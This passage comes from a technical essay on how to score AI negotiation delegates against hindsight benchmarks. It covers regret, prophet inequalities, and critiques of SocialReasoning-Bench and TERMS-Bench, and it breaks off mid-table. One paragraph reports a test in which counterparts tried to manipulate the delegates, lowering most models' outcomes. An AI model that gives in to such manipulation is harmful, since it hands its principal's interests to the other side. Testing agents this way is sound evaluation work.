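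When conditions are stable, the average earned by the best single price in hindsight also approaches the ex-ante optimum, $25 per deal, as the number of deals grows. After one deal, that price is the seller's minimum, so the benchmark equals the full hindsight optimum and averages $50. After two deals, one price has to serve both sellers, and the average falls to $41.67 per deal. A delegate that still earns much less than the best single price after thousands of deals has failed to learn something it could have learned from its own results. In the first few deals, the same shortfall may result only from trying different offers.

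A delegate can have no regret by this standard and still do badly if conditions change. Suppose every seller will take $20 in winter and $60 in summer, with as many deals in each season. The best single offer, either $20 or $60, earns an average of $40 per deal. A delegate that noticed the seasons would average $60, which is $20 more. The comparison with the best single offer also assumes that sellers would have behaved the same way if the delegate had made other offers, which may be false if they respond to its past behaviour.

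### When the price-setter is an intermediary

The best-known regret results for trade between a buyer and a seller who both have secret limits concern a platform, not a delegate. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral Trade*, study an intermediary that meets a new buyer and seller in each of T rounds and proposes one price to both. They trade if the price lies between their limits. The intermediary wants to maximise the total gain of the two sides, and its benchmark is the fixed price with the highest expected total. The lowest regret it can guarantee depends on what it sees and on how the limits arise:

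| What the intermediary sees after each round | How the limits arise | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | Same odds every round | √T |
| Only who accepted | Same odds every round; the two limits are independent and have bounded densities | T^(2/3) |
| Only who accepted | Same odds every round, but independence or bounded density fails | T |
| Either | Any sequence | T |

When regret grows at a rate of T, the regret per round need not shrink. An intermediary that sees only acceptances has a harder task than a delegate, because when both parties accept $50, it does not learn whether their joint gain was $1 or $100. A delegate knows its principal's limit, so it knows what each deal earned.

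The method that achieves T^(2/3) regret first proposes random prices for about T^(2/3) rounds. The gain at a given price depends on how far the buyers' limits lie above it and the sellers' below it, and the intermediary can estimate both from the responses to the random prices. It then chooses among about T^(1/3) evenly spaced prices with a standard trial-and-error algorithm. If the two limits are correlated, two markets can produce the same acceptances but have different best prices. If the densities are unbounded, one exact price may be far better than all its neighbours, and the intermediary may never find it.

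These rates describe the long run and can be uninformative for a realistic number of deals. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove the √T rate with a constant of up to 1,144,240. Since regret cannot exceed T on their scale, that bound is uninformative until T passes a trillion rounds. If a sharper statistical inequality that others have conjectured is true, the constant falls below 11.

The rates also depend on what the intermediary may do. According to *Optimal Online Learning in Bilateral Trade Through Interest* (Ma, Song and Tong, 2026), earlier researchers reduced the regret for arbitrary sequences from T to about T^(3/4) by letting the intermediary use profits from some trades to subsidize others. The paper shows that the rate falls to about T^(5/7) if those profits earn enough interest. Both results use the best fixed price as the benchmark. Against a stronger benchmark, the best feasible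 mixture of separate prices for buyer and seller, no algorithm can make the regret per round vanish for arbitrary sequences. An evaluator who reports that a trading algorithm has "no regret" therefore has to name the benchmark.

### Offers that arrive one at a time

In some negotiations the delegate chooses among offers instead of setting a price. Suppose two sellers name prices in turn, and the delegate must accept or decline the first offer before it hears the second. The first seller asks $90, which would leave a surplus of $10. There is a 10% chance that the second seller will give the bicycle away; otherwise, the second seller will ask more than $100.

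The delegate gains $10 if it accepts the first offer. If it waits, it gains $100 one time in ten, which is also $10 on average. Someone who could foresee the second price would wait only when the bicycle would be free, averaging 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10, or $19. Without that foresight, a perfect delegate gets 53% of the hindsight optimum. If the gain from the first offer is $1 and the chance of a free bicycle is 1%, it gets $1 out of $1.99, just over half.

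The share cannot fall below one half, for any number of independent offers with known odds. Mathematicians proved this result, the prophet inequality, in the late 1970s and named it after the imaginary rival who foresees every offer. The delegate can secure the half by accepting the first offer with a surplus of at least τ = E[M]/2, where M is the largest surplus among all the offers. Let q be the chance that at least one offer reaches τ.

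- With probability q the delegate accepts an offer and gains at least τ, which contributes qτ to its average.
- It also gains any excess over τ. When a given offer arrives, the delegate is still looking with probability at least 1 − q, whatever that offer is worth. The excess therefore contributes at least (1 − q)(E[M] − τ), which equals (1 − q)τ.

Together these come to at least τ, half of what the prophet gains on average. A delegate choosing among offers has this guarantee because it sees what each offer is worth before it decides. The take-it-or-leave-it delegate's share, by contrast, can fall towards zero.

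If the delegate does not know the odds but the offers arrive in random order, it can let about 37% of them pass and then accept the first that beats all the earlier ones. In the worst case, this rule gets 1/e of the hindsight optimum, and no other rule guarantees more. *Additively Competitive Secretaries* (2026) proposes judging such rules by their worst-case regret instead of their competitive ratio. Both measures compare the delegate with someone who has seen every offer.

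In the two-seller example, comparison with the best deal in hindsight makes a perfect delegate look about half as good as it should. *Online Stochastic Max-Weight Bipartite Matching* (Papadimitriou, Pollner and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the best online policy as a benchmark. This policy is computed from the odds with unlimited computing power, but each decision can depend only on events that have already happened. It is the ex-ante optimum for decisions made in sequence, and in the two-seller example it earns $10, the same as the delegate.

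Papadimitriou and colleagues study how to irrevocably match taxis with passengers who may or may not appear, in a known order and with known probabilities. No algorithm can guarantee more than half of the prophet's gain, because the problem includes cases like the two sellers. They found a fast algorithm that guarantees at least 51% of what the best online policy earns, and they report that later ideas raise this to 52.6%. *Online Stochastic Matching with Unknown Arrival Order* (2025) gives an algorithm that also guarantees more than half of what the best online policy earns, without knowing the order in which passengers will come.

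The proof uses a limit that applies to every policy without foresight. Whether a passenger appears is independent of whether a given taxi is still free, so the chance of matching the two is at most the chance that the passenger appears times the chance that the taxi is free. In the bicycle example, if the delegate accepts the first offer with probability a, its chance of getting the free bicycle is at most 0.1 × (1 − a). Its average gain is therefore at most 10a + 100 × 0.1 × (1 − a), which is $10 for any a. The limit doesn't apply to the prophet because it declines the first offer exactly when the second will be free.

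A shortfall against the best online policy cannot come from missing information, so it measures only how well the delegate used what it knew. The delegate may still have had no practical way to avoid it. Papadimitriou and colleagues prove that even approximating the best policy beyond a certain accuracy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

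## Was the best deal in hindsight ever available?

When the delegate makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the seller accepts any price at or above their minimum, so that minimum determines what a buyer with hindsight could have gained. But most negotiations last several rounds, and a seller may then refuse a price above the minimum in the hope of a better one. A seller who would sell the bicycle for $20 may turn down $30 today if the buyer seems likely to offer $60 tomorrow. An evaluator who later learns that the minimum was $20 knows that a deal at $30 would have suited both sides, but not whether any delegate could have got the seller to agree to it.

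### Three hindsight optima

The phrase "best deal in hindsight" can refer to three different amounts:

- The **limit-price optimum** is what the principal would gain from a deal exactly at the counterpart's limit.
- The **known-behaviour optimum** is the highest average gain that any policy could earn from this particular counterpart, given its limit and the way it responds to offers.
- The **known-draws optimum** is the highest gain that any policy could earn if the delegate also knew how the counterpart's random choices would turn out.

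Suppose a seller with a minimum of $20 will hear one offer from a buyer who values the item at $100. The seller tosses a coin beforehand to decide whether to hold out for $40 or for $60. The limit-price optimum is $80, the difference between the buyer's value and the seller's minimum. A delegate that knows about the coin but not how it landed can offer $40, which succeeds half the time and earns $30 on average, or $60, which always succeeds and earns $40, so the known-behaviour optimum is $40. A delegate that also knew how the coin had landed would gain $60 or $40, so the known-draws optimum averages $50. If the delegate offers $60 and gains $40, an evaluator can report that it secured 50%, 80% or 100% of the best deal in hindsight, depending on whether the comparison is with the limit-price, known-draws or known-behaviour optimum. However, $20 of the limit-price optimum was never available,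 since this seller refuses every offer below $40.

The three amounts always come in this order if the counterpart never accepts a deal beyond its limit. Knowing the draws cannot hurt the delegate, and no deal the counterpart would accept is better for the principal than one at the counterpart's limit. The ex-ante optimum is at most the average known-behaviour optimum, because a delegate without hindsight must use the same policy against every kind of counterpart.

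Random choices matter a lot when the counterpart is a language model, because it can answer the same offer differently each time. If an evaluator runs the same negotiation fifty times and uses the best result as the standard, that standard is close to the known-draws optimum and is partly due to luck.

The sealed-bid game from section 2 shows how the choice of optimum changes the information gap. The best bid against sellers with uniformly distributed minimums earns $28.13 on average, compared with a limit-price optimum of $50. In the linear equilibrium, a seller with a minimum s below $75 asks for 2s/3 + $25, which is more than s. Suppose that sellers with higher minimums, who never trade in this equilibrium, ask for exactly their minimum. A buyer who knew what each seller would ask could match it and gain $40.63 on average. Knowing the asks could therefore recover $12.50 of the $21.88 gap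 between the perfect delegate and the limit-price optimum. It could not recover the other $9.38, because that part of the gap comes from sellers asking for more than their minimums.

### Two offers for the bicycle

Now let the delegate make two offers, the second higher than the first, to a seller who accepts any offer at or above the minimum as soon as it arrives. With offers of p and q dollars, the average gain is

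(100 − p) × p/100 + (100 − q) × (q − p)/100.

The best q for a given p is halfway between p and $100, and the best p for a given q is half of q. Both conditions hold only when p is $33.33 and q is $66.67. A third of all sellers then accept the lower offer, which leaves the principal $66.67, and another third accept the higher one, which leaves $33.33. The average gain is $33.33, a third more than the $25 from a single offer.

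A patient seller who foresees the second offer will not accept the first. Even a seller with a minimum of $10 refuses $33.33 when $66.67 is coming. Two in three sellers then accept, all at $66.67, and the delegate gains $22.22 on average. It would have done better with a single offer of $50.

More offers increase both effects. The table shows the average gain from evenly spaced offers, such as $20, $40, $60 and $80.

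| Number of offers | Seller accepts the first offer at or above the minimum | Seller waits for the last offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| 2 | $33.33 | $22.22 |
| 4 | $40.00 | $16.00 |
| 9 | $45.00 | $9.00 |

A delegate that raises its offer in small enough steps gains almost the full $50 against impatient sellers without knowing anyone's minimum, but gives almost everything away against patient ones. The sellers' minimums are the same in both columns, so someone who knows only the minimums cannot tell which policy the delegate should have followed.

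A delegate might try to discourage waiting by making the second offer uncertain. Suppose it offers $50 and, if the seller refuses, tosses a coin to decide whether to offer $60 or leave. A seller with a minimum of $40 gains $10 by accepting at once and $10 on average by waiting. Sellers with lower minimums therefore accept $50, and those with minimums between $40 and $60 wait. The delegate earns 0.4 × $50 from the sellers who accept at once and 0.2 × 0.5 × $40 from those who wait, or $24 in total. It would earn the same amount by tossing a coin to choose between a single offer of $40 and a single offer of $60.

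The same holds for any haggling plan that the delegate announces and keeps to, if the seller is risk neutral and loses nothing by waiting. The plan earns an average of what various single offers would earn, and an average cannot exceed the best of them. Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, proved the equivalent result for a seller who meets buyers one at a time. Haggling lets the seller charge eager buyers more, but it also encourages them to refuse high prices, and the second effect is larger, so the seller should quote each buyer one firm price. With one buyer left and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, that price is 0.5, which corresponds to the delegate's $50.

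The result depends on the delegate being able to keep its word not to raise its offer. Once a seller has refused $50, the delegate knows that the seller's minimum is above $50, and a new offer of $75 would earn $12.50 on average. But if sellers expect a higher offer, they refuse the $50. Riley and Zeckhauser remark that a vendor who can get away with it would ideally claim that the price is fixed and relent only when the sale would otherwise be lost.

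Another exception arises when there are only a few counterparts, because it can then be worth going back to one who has already refused. In one of Riley and Zeckhauser's examples with two buyers, this option raises the seller's expected profit from 44/64 to 47/64. *Possibly Final Offers* finds that making offers which may or may not be final can also be worthwhile if the counterpart is risk averse, since a risk-averse seller would accept a lower price to avoid the chance of losing the deal.

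### Policy regret

An evaluator can mistake an unavailable deal for the best one by combining one policy's offers with a seller's reactions to another. Suppose a patient seller with a minimum of $10 refuses $33.33 and then sells for $66.67. The evaluator might conclude that the delegate should have offered $10 last, since the seller had no further offer to wait for and would have accepted. But the seller refused $33.33 only because $66.67 was coming. A seller who knew the delegate would finish at $10 would have taken the $33.33.

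Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, found the same mistake in the standard definition of regret for repeated decisions. Let u_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the delegate's gain from deal t after offers x₁ to x_t. The definition has to include the earlier offers because the counterpart may react to them. The regret against always offering y can then mean two things:

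- Standard regret = Σ u_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y) − Σ u_t(x₁, …, x_t)
- Policy regret = Σ u_t(y, …, y) − Σ u_t(x₁, …, x_t)

Standard regret changes one offer at a time and leaves the counterpart's reactions as they were to the offers the delegate actually made. Policy regret replays the negotiation from the start and lets the counterpart react to the alternative offers. The two are equal if the counterpart ignores the delegate's earlier offers.

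They can be far apart if it does not. Suppose the delegate buys a bicycle every week from the same dealer, whose limit price is $20. The dealer accepts $30 from a buyer who has never paid more but, after one sale at $60, refuses anything lower from then on. The delegate pays $60 every week for a year (52 weeks), for a total gain of $2,080. Standard regret holds the dealer's actual reactions fixed, so a constant offer of $30 would have succeeded only in the first week. The best constant offer was therefore $60, and the standard regret is zero. If the evaluator instead replays the year with an offer of $30 each week, the dealer accepts every time and the gain is $3,640, so the policy regret is $1,560. The limit-price optimum is $4,160, but no policy could have earned the last $520 because the dealer never sells for $20.

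Standard regret can reward the wrong behaviour. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action after which its opponent always makes every option equally bad, and then repeats that action. Its regret stops growing even though it hasn't learned to do better, because the alternatives now do just as badly.

Policy regret corrects the comparison, but it still relies on hindsight. Arora and colleagues prove that for any learner there is an opponent against whom policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This opponent picks one opening move that the learner might make and, if the learner makes it, punishes the learner in every later round. The learner cannot know in advance which move that is. Similarly, the delegate may have had no reason to suspect that one payment of $60 would fix the dealer's price for the rest of the year.

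Learning becomes possible if the counterpart forgets earlier offers. A delegate can then keep each offer unchanged for a batch of consecutive deals, long enough that most of the reactions are to that offer, and compare the batches' average gains. Arora and colleagues show that this method turns a standard regret on the order of √T over T rounds into a policy regret on the order of T^(2/3), so learning is slower overall when the delegate must also learn how the counterpart reacts.

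### SocialReasoning-Bench

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (May 2026) tests AI delegates on a multi-round version of the bicycle problem. It scores both what the delegate obtained and how it negotiated.

In the marketplace tasks, the delegate buys one product from a seller whose limit is below the buyer's, so a deal is always possible. The seller's opening price is above the buyer's limit. According to Microsoft's *Generating data*, a language model writes the product catalogue and the profiles that contain the hidden limits, and the default set has 280 tasks with 24 products.

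In the calendar tasks, the delegate schedules a meeting for a principal with known preferences among the hours of one day. The other side's preferences are the exact reverse. The bargaining range is the set of hours when both are free, and it always includes at least three hours that the principal values differently. The opening request always conflicts with something in the principal's calendar.

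The outcome score, called Outcome Optimality, is the delegate's share of the limit-price optimum. It runs from 0 for the outcome in the bargaining range that is best for the counterpart to 1 for the one that is best for the principal. When a buyer with limit b pays price p to a seller with limit s, the buyer's delegate scores (b − p)/(b − s). For example, a delegate with a limit of $100 that pays $60 to a seller with a minimum of $20 scores 0.5.

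The process score, called Due Diligence, is the proportion of the delegate's moves that match those a rule-based "reasonable agent" would have made in the same situations. This agent gathers relevant information before acting, opens with a position that favours the principal, and concedes only when it has exhausted better options.

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* post gives two reasons for scoring a delegate's process as well as its outcome. The outcome score alone doesn't separate skill from luck, because a delegate can score well by accepting the first proposal unread if it happens to be good. The process score also helps explain poor outcomes, which suggest negligence if the process was careless and a lack of ability if it was careful. The post treats the two scores together as a measure of the duty of care, a term from agency law.

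Four models served as delegates: GPT-4.1 with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the last three with high reasoning settings. The counterpart was always Gemini 3 Flash with medium reasoning effort. It made the first proposal, and the talks lasted at most ten rounds. Each delegate negotiated once with a basic prompt, which described only its role and tools, and once with a "defensive" prompt, which also told it to consult every source and press for the best possible outcome.

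The delegates completed nearly all the tasks, but in the marketplace all four models scored at or near zero, meaning they paid about the most their principals could accept. They did better in the calendar tasks but still averaged below the midpoint. The defensive prompt helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its outcome score by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in the marketplace. It made almost no difference to GPT-4.1.

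Microsoft Research then divided each score at 0.5 and sorted the tasks into four categories:

| | Diligence below 0.5 | Diligence 0.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 0.5 or higher | Lucky | Robust |
| Outcome below 0.5 | Negligent | Ineffective |

Every model was robust in more than half of the calendar tasks, with GPT-4.1 at 63% and Gemini 3 Flash at 90%. In the marketplace, GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of tasks. The other three models were ineffective in about 90%, meaning they mostly did what the reasonable agent would have done but still obtained little.

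The researchers also had counterparts try to manipulate the delegates. In the calendar tasks, this lowered outcomes considerably for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the manipulative requests more often. In the marketplace, outcomes were about as low as with ordinary sellers.

### What "ineffective" can show

Microsoft Research reads an ineffective result as a sign of a capability gap. This would follow if a more capable delegate could have obtained a better price from the same seller. The outcome score cannot establish that, because it depends on what the seller could have accepted, not on what it would have conceded. If a seller refused to go below the buyer's limit, every delegate would score near zero, however low the seller's own limit was.

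The benchmark can also class a perfect delegate's work as "ineffective". Under the harsh distribution from section 2, where every offer from $0 to $99 earns an average of $1, a delegate that always offers $99 follows a best policy. It keeps $1 from each deal, which is less than half the available surplus in the half of deals where the surplus exceeds $2. If the delegate's process also matched that of the reasonable agent, the benchmark would class those deals as ineffective.

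Two of Microsoft's findings suggest that the buyers were nevertheless at fault for at least part of the result. First, the defensive prompt gained GPT-5.4 another 12% of the bargaining range on average without changing the seller or the limits, so the seller was willing to concede at least that much more than it did under the basic prompt. Second, prices ended up close to the buyer's limit in task after task. The seller does not know that limit, so the lowest price it would accept is unlikely to have been near it so often. More probably, the buyers kept giving way until they reached their limits. But the seller's opening price is always above the buyer's limit, and if it is usually only slightly above, a seller that conceded little could produce the same pattern.

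To find out, the evaluator could let simple programs bargain with the same seller. One program might refuse to pay more than a quarter of the way up the bargaining range, another more than half, and so on. After running each program many times, the evaluator could use the highest average gain as a lower bound on the known-behaviour optimum. If the seller often sold at the midpoint to a firm buyer, scores near zero would clearly be the delegates' failure. Microsoft Research reports no such figure for its seller.

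It also does not report what the reasonable agent would earn, and closely matching a policy is a merit only if the policy is good. Conceding step by step after trying better options resembles the rising offers for the bicycle. This is an excellent policy if the seller accepts the first tolerable offer, but if the seller waits, nine evenly spaced offers earn $9 on average, compared with $25 for a single firm offer. Repeated concessions could therefore both earn a delegate a high diligence score and lead it to pay almost its principal's limit. Neither score measures whether Gemini 3 Flash, as the seller, waits in this way.

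The opposite error is also possible. Against patient sellers, the best policy is to make one firm offer of $50 for the bicycle and then leave. If the seller's minimum is $20, a delegate following this policy pays $50 and scores 0.63 for the outcome. But its diligence score might fall below 0.5 because it never makes the reasonable agent's gradual concessions, and its success would then count as luck.

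The process score is more reliable when it concerns information the delegate had access to. In one calendar task, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal without checking the principal's availability, and the meeting clashed with another. The delegate had access to the calendar, so the mistake is clear without knowing anything about the counterpart. GPT-4.1's negligence in the marketplace is partly the same kind of mistake, since it neither gathered information nor argued for its principal, but how much money this lost again depends on the seller.

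Using one fixed seller makes the comparison between delegates fair, because a difference between their average scores reflects the delegates and not the seller. The distance between a score and 1 does not reflect the delegate alone. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) raises the related objection that outcomes depend on which language model plays the counterpart.

Liu's own test uses a scripted counterpart instead. The counterpart starts from an opening position and accepts any proposal within its current cap. After each refusal, it moves a fixed fraction of the way from its latest offer to that cap. The cap rises if the delegate presents relevant evidence or escalates the dispute. Because the rules are fixed, Liu can calculate the best result a faithful delegate could reach in each case. A score of 1 means the delegate reached that result, not the counterpart's theoretical limit.

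A rule-based delegate that sees only what the tested models see scores 0.70 on average in this test. The best of 17 open-weight models, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, scores 0.32. The rule-based delegate has an advantage because Liu wrote it knowing how the test names its documents. Its score is still evidence of what this counterpart would concede, and Microsoft's marketplace test has no such evidence. The script also lets Liu replay a negotiation with one change. When the rule-based delegate adds a sentence that reveals its principal's limit, the counterpart offers exactly that limit and holds to it, and the score falls from 0.70 to zero.

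### Trading chips with full information

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different hindsight optimum. Its experiment compares the total gains of groups of people, language models and purpose-built programs with the greatest total gain a fully informed planner could have arranged for the group.

Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A game has two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00, with all amounts equally likely. The players take turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another, and each proposes three times. The other two decide at the same time whether to accept, and if both do, one of them is picked at random to trade. A player's surplus is the increase in the value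 of their chips.

The researchers calculate the upper bound by finding the distribution of chips with the highest total value, subject to three conditions: the number of chips of each colour stays the same, no holding is negative, and nobody ends up worse off than at the start. This is a linear programme, which a computer solves quickly. The calculation uses all the private values and does not require the players to propose or accept anything. The bound is therefore closest to the limit-price optimum, but it measures the group's total rather than one principal's gain.

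The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games. They then repeated the same games with groups of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, both in versions from May 2024, and with groups of Bayesian agents. Each group contained only one kind of player. The average shares of the upper bound, with the simpler of two prompts for the language models, were:

| Players | 2 colours | 3 colours | 4 colours |
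|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |

A Bayesian agent tracks which private values the other players might have. It proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself, assuming that others accept any swap that immediately benefits them. After each response, it rules out the values inconsistent with that response. It also accepts every swap that immediately benefits it, so the assumption is true in a group of Bayesian agents.

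The Bayesian agents had no more information than the people did, so their results show that missing information alone does not explain why the groups of people stopped at 54% to 60% of the bound, at least with three or four colours. With two colours, there was no statistically significant difference between the surpluses of the two kinds of group. But the Bayesian results are not an ex-ante optimum. Each agent considers only the immediate gain from a swap, so a better policy may exist. The results also do not show what one person could have gained by playing like a Bayesian agent among other people. The agents' demanding proposals often failed even in their own groups, and people who care about fairness might have refused more of them.

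The group total also doesn't show how the players shared it. With three colours, GPT-4o and people reached similar totals, but a successful proposal earned the proposer $0.44 on average for GPT-4o, $1.21 for people and $3.17 for Bayesian agents. GPT-4o offered about 1.8 chips for every chip it asked for, while people offered about one. GPT-4o players lose little by being this generous to each other, because each also receives generous offers. A delegate that was as generous to a less generous counterpart would give its principal's surplus to the other side.

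Qian and colleagues also look back at individual decisions and divide them into three classes. A decision causes no regret if no later move would have yielded a higher surplus. It causes *forced regret* if a better opportunity came later but the player's earlier choices had ruled it out. It causes *unforced regret* if the player could have made a better move and did not.

In one game, a player valued blue chips at $0.30 and red chips at $0.10, and gained $1.80 by swapping nine reds for nine blues. On the next turn, someone offered ten blues for ten reds, which would have been worth $2.00, but the player had only one red left. This is forced regret, although nothing suggests the player made a mistake. The better offer had not yet arrived when the player traded, and taking a guaranteed $1.80 may well have been the right choice.

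Later in the same game, another player declined to trade three blue chips for two green ones, a swap worth $0.10, and never made up for it. This is unforced regret, and it is better evidence of a mistake because the player knew the swap's value at the time. It is still not conclusive, since with two turns left the player might reasonably have kept the blue chips in the hope of a better offer.

GPT-4o often had forced regret because it committed its chips early. The paper reports that people and language models also had considerable unforced regret when they made proposals, but this finding is hard to interpret because a footnote says the paper does not classify proposals this way.

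Both classes share the weakness of standard regret. The analysis changes one decision and assumes the later opportunities would have been the same. All players can see each other's holdings and the history of trades, so if the first player had kept the red chips, the offer of ten blues might never have come. Measuring that player's actual loss would require replaying the game from the first turn, with the other two players free to respond differently.

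## How can an evaluator find the best policy without hindsight?

If the delegate makes only one offer, an evaluator can find the ex-ante optimum with brief algebra. In a longer negotiation, the best offer depends on what the delegate will learn from the reply and what it will do next. The evaluator can still calculate the optimum exactly by working backwards from the last round, provided they know how common each kind of counterpart is and how each responds.

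### Working back from the last round

Suppose again that the delegate can make two offers for the bicycle, and the seller accepts the first one at or above the minimum. If the seller refuses an offer of p dollars, the minimum must be above p. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, every amount from p to $100 is then equally likely. The best second offer is halfway between p and $100. It succeeds half the time and gains (100 − p)/2 when it does, so this second offer is worth (100 − p)/4 on average.

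The value of the first offer is what it earns if the seller accepts, plus the value of the second offer if the seller refuses:

(100 − p) × p/100 + (100 − p)/4 × (100 − p)/100

This is highest when p is $33.33. The average gain is then also $33.33, as in section 4.

This method, called backward induction, works for any number of rounds because each step needs only the value of the step after it. The evaluator must track the delegate's belief, meaning the probability it should give to each kind of counterpart after the replies so far. For the bicycle, the highest offer the seller has refused is enough to describe the belief. In most negotiations, beliefs are more complicated and a computer has to approximate them.

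### A scripted counterpart

Zhang and colleagues set up such a calculation for TERMS-Bench, which they released in May 2026. The delegate is a buyer or a seller and haggles over a price between 0 and 100 for at most ten rounds. The counterpart is a program with a hidden limit, a hidden urgency between 0 and 1, and a hidden stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. It follows fixed rules:

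- It never accepts an offer beyond its limit. The chance that it accepts any other offer rises with the value of the offer, its urgency and the number of rounds that have passed, and also depends on how the delegate has conceded so far.
- If it does not accept, it usually moves its own price part of the way towards its limit, with some random noise.
- From the fifth round it may walk away, but only if the delegate's latest offer is beyond its limit.

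With the published settings, a seller with a limit of $40 and an urgency of 0.5 has a 58% chance of accepting $60 in the first round and an 85% chance in the last (not counting the effect of earlier offers). It has only a 30% chance of accepting $40 in the first round. Even a delegate that knew the limit could not count on getting that price, so the known-behaviour optimum is below the limit-price optimum here too.

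Once the program has set its move, GPT-5.2 writes the accompanying message in a mood and posture that the program specifies. With some counterparts, the mood and posture reflect the hidden stance, but they never change the price. The counterparts come in six families, which differ mainly in how strongly they react to the delegate's concessions and how much their cues reveal.

Zhang and colleagues find the best policy by dividing the possible counterparts into a grid by limit, urgency (five levels) and stance (three types). After each reply, they use Bayes' rule to update the probability of every cell. A computer compares the available moves by working back from the last round. Accepting is worth the surplus at the counterpart's current price, and leaving is worth zero. The value of a new offer is an average over all cells, using the offer's surplus if the counterpart accepts and the value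 of the next round if the counterpart makes another offer.

The reference policy does not know the counterpart's type (its limit, urgency and stance), but it knows more than the tested delegates did. It sees the cues directly, while a delegate has to infer them from the message. The TERMS-Bench website describes the delegates as receiving the cues too, but the prompt printed in the paper mentions only a price and a message. The reference policy also knows which family it faces, how that family responds and how common each type is. Extra information cannot hurt a perfect policy, so the reference value, if calculated exactly, would be at or above the delegates' ex-ante optimum.

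The grid can have the opposite effect, because a policy computed on a coarse grid may perform badly for values between the grid points. The paper lists steps of 50 for the limit, which would leave only three limits on a scale from 0 to 100. Elsewhere it counts about 300 types, which would require about twenty limits. The quality of the reference policy depends on which grid was used for the reported results.

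### Closed deals and captured surplus

Thirteen language models and three simple rules each played the same 1,800 negotiations. Each rule concedes a fixed share of the remaining distance to its own limit with every offer. A deal was possible in two-thirds of the negotiations. The middle column of figures below shows the delegate's average share of the bargaining range in those cases, counting a missed deal as zero.

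| Delegate | Possible deals closed | Share of bargaining range | Oracle measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66.0% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8% | 64.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 63.9% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 60.4% | 67.7% |
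| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 65.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 97.1% | 59.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% | 59.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 22.2% |
| Rule: concede 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Rule: concede 10% | 94.5% | 29.0% | 33.3% |
| Rule: concede 1% | 92.2% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, the models closed nearly every possible deal but captured only 52% to 69% of the bargaining range. Of these twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed the most deals and captured the smallest share of the range. In the 600 negotiations where no price suited both sides, Qwen3.6-Plus made one deal and the other twelve models made none.

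Settling quickly explains part of the lost surplus. When Doubao was a seller and made the first offer, it finished in 2.1 rounds on average and captured 55% of the range in the deals it closed. GLM-5.1 took 5.0 rounds and Claude Opus 4.6 took 4.4, and both captured at least 75%. The scoring does not reward speed, and this counterpart concedes to any delegate that waits. Suppose a neutral seller with a limit of $40 and an urgency of 0.5 opens at $80. If the delegate keeps repeating the same very low offer, the seller will next ask about $70, $62, $56 and $52, apart from noise. The seller cannot walk away during those rounds.

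### What the oracle measure compares

The last column of the table divides a delegate's average surplus by that of an "oracle". In the main text, this oracle is the reference policy, which acts on beliefs without knowing the counterpart's type, but an appendix table describes a "full-information oracle" that earns 15.00 per negotiation. A delegate's distance from the reference policy is mostly policy shortfall, while its distance from a fully informed oracle also includes the information gap.

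Given the published numbers, the oracle cannot be the best fully informed policy. Its score of 15.00 is an average over all negotiations, including the third in which no deal was possible, so it averaged 22.50 in the others. The median bargaining range was 24.6 wide, so the oracle captured about 91% of it. In a separate experiment with the same kinds of counterpart, GPT-5 captured 97% after the prompt revealed the counterpart's type, and the best fully informed policy must do at least as well with the same information. The oracle may instead be the policy that acts on beliefs, or a fully informed policy weakened by the coarse grid.

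The paper also states that the measure is perfectly correlated with the share of the range captured in closed deals, which cannot be right either. GPT-4o-mini captured a larger share than the 10% rule did in the deals it closed (36% against 31%), but its oracle score is lower (22% against 33%). The score is lower because the measure counts missed deals as zero, and GPT-4o-mini missed almost half the deals.

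If the oracle is the reference policy, twelve of the models earned 23% to 43% less than a slightly better-informed policy would have. This gap is much closer to a policy shortfall than the distance from the counterpart's limit is, but it still doesn't measure that shortfall exactly.

### Inference, uncertainty and control

Zhang and colleagues also tried to find out why the delegates fell short. They ran the same negotiations under three conditions. In the first, the delegate had to infer the counterpart's type from prices and messages. In the second, it also received a summary of the correct beliefs in every round, calculated by Bayes' rule. In the third, it learned the counterpart's actual type. They then split the distance from the reference policy into three parts:

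reference − own inference = (exact beliefs − own inference) + (type revealed − exact beliefs) + (reference − type revealed)

They call the three parts inference, uncertainty and control. The paper gives these shares of the total distance for four models, with the few missing values filled in here so that each row adds up to 100%:

| Delegate | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
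| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
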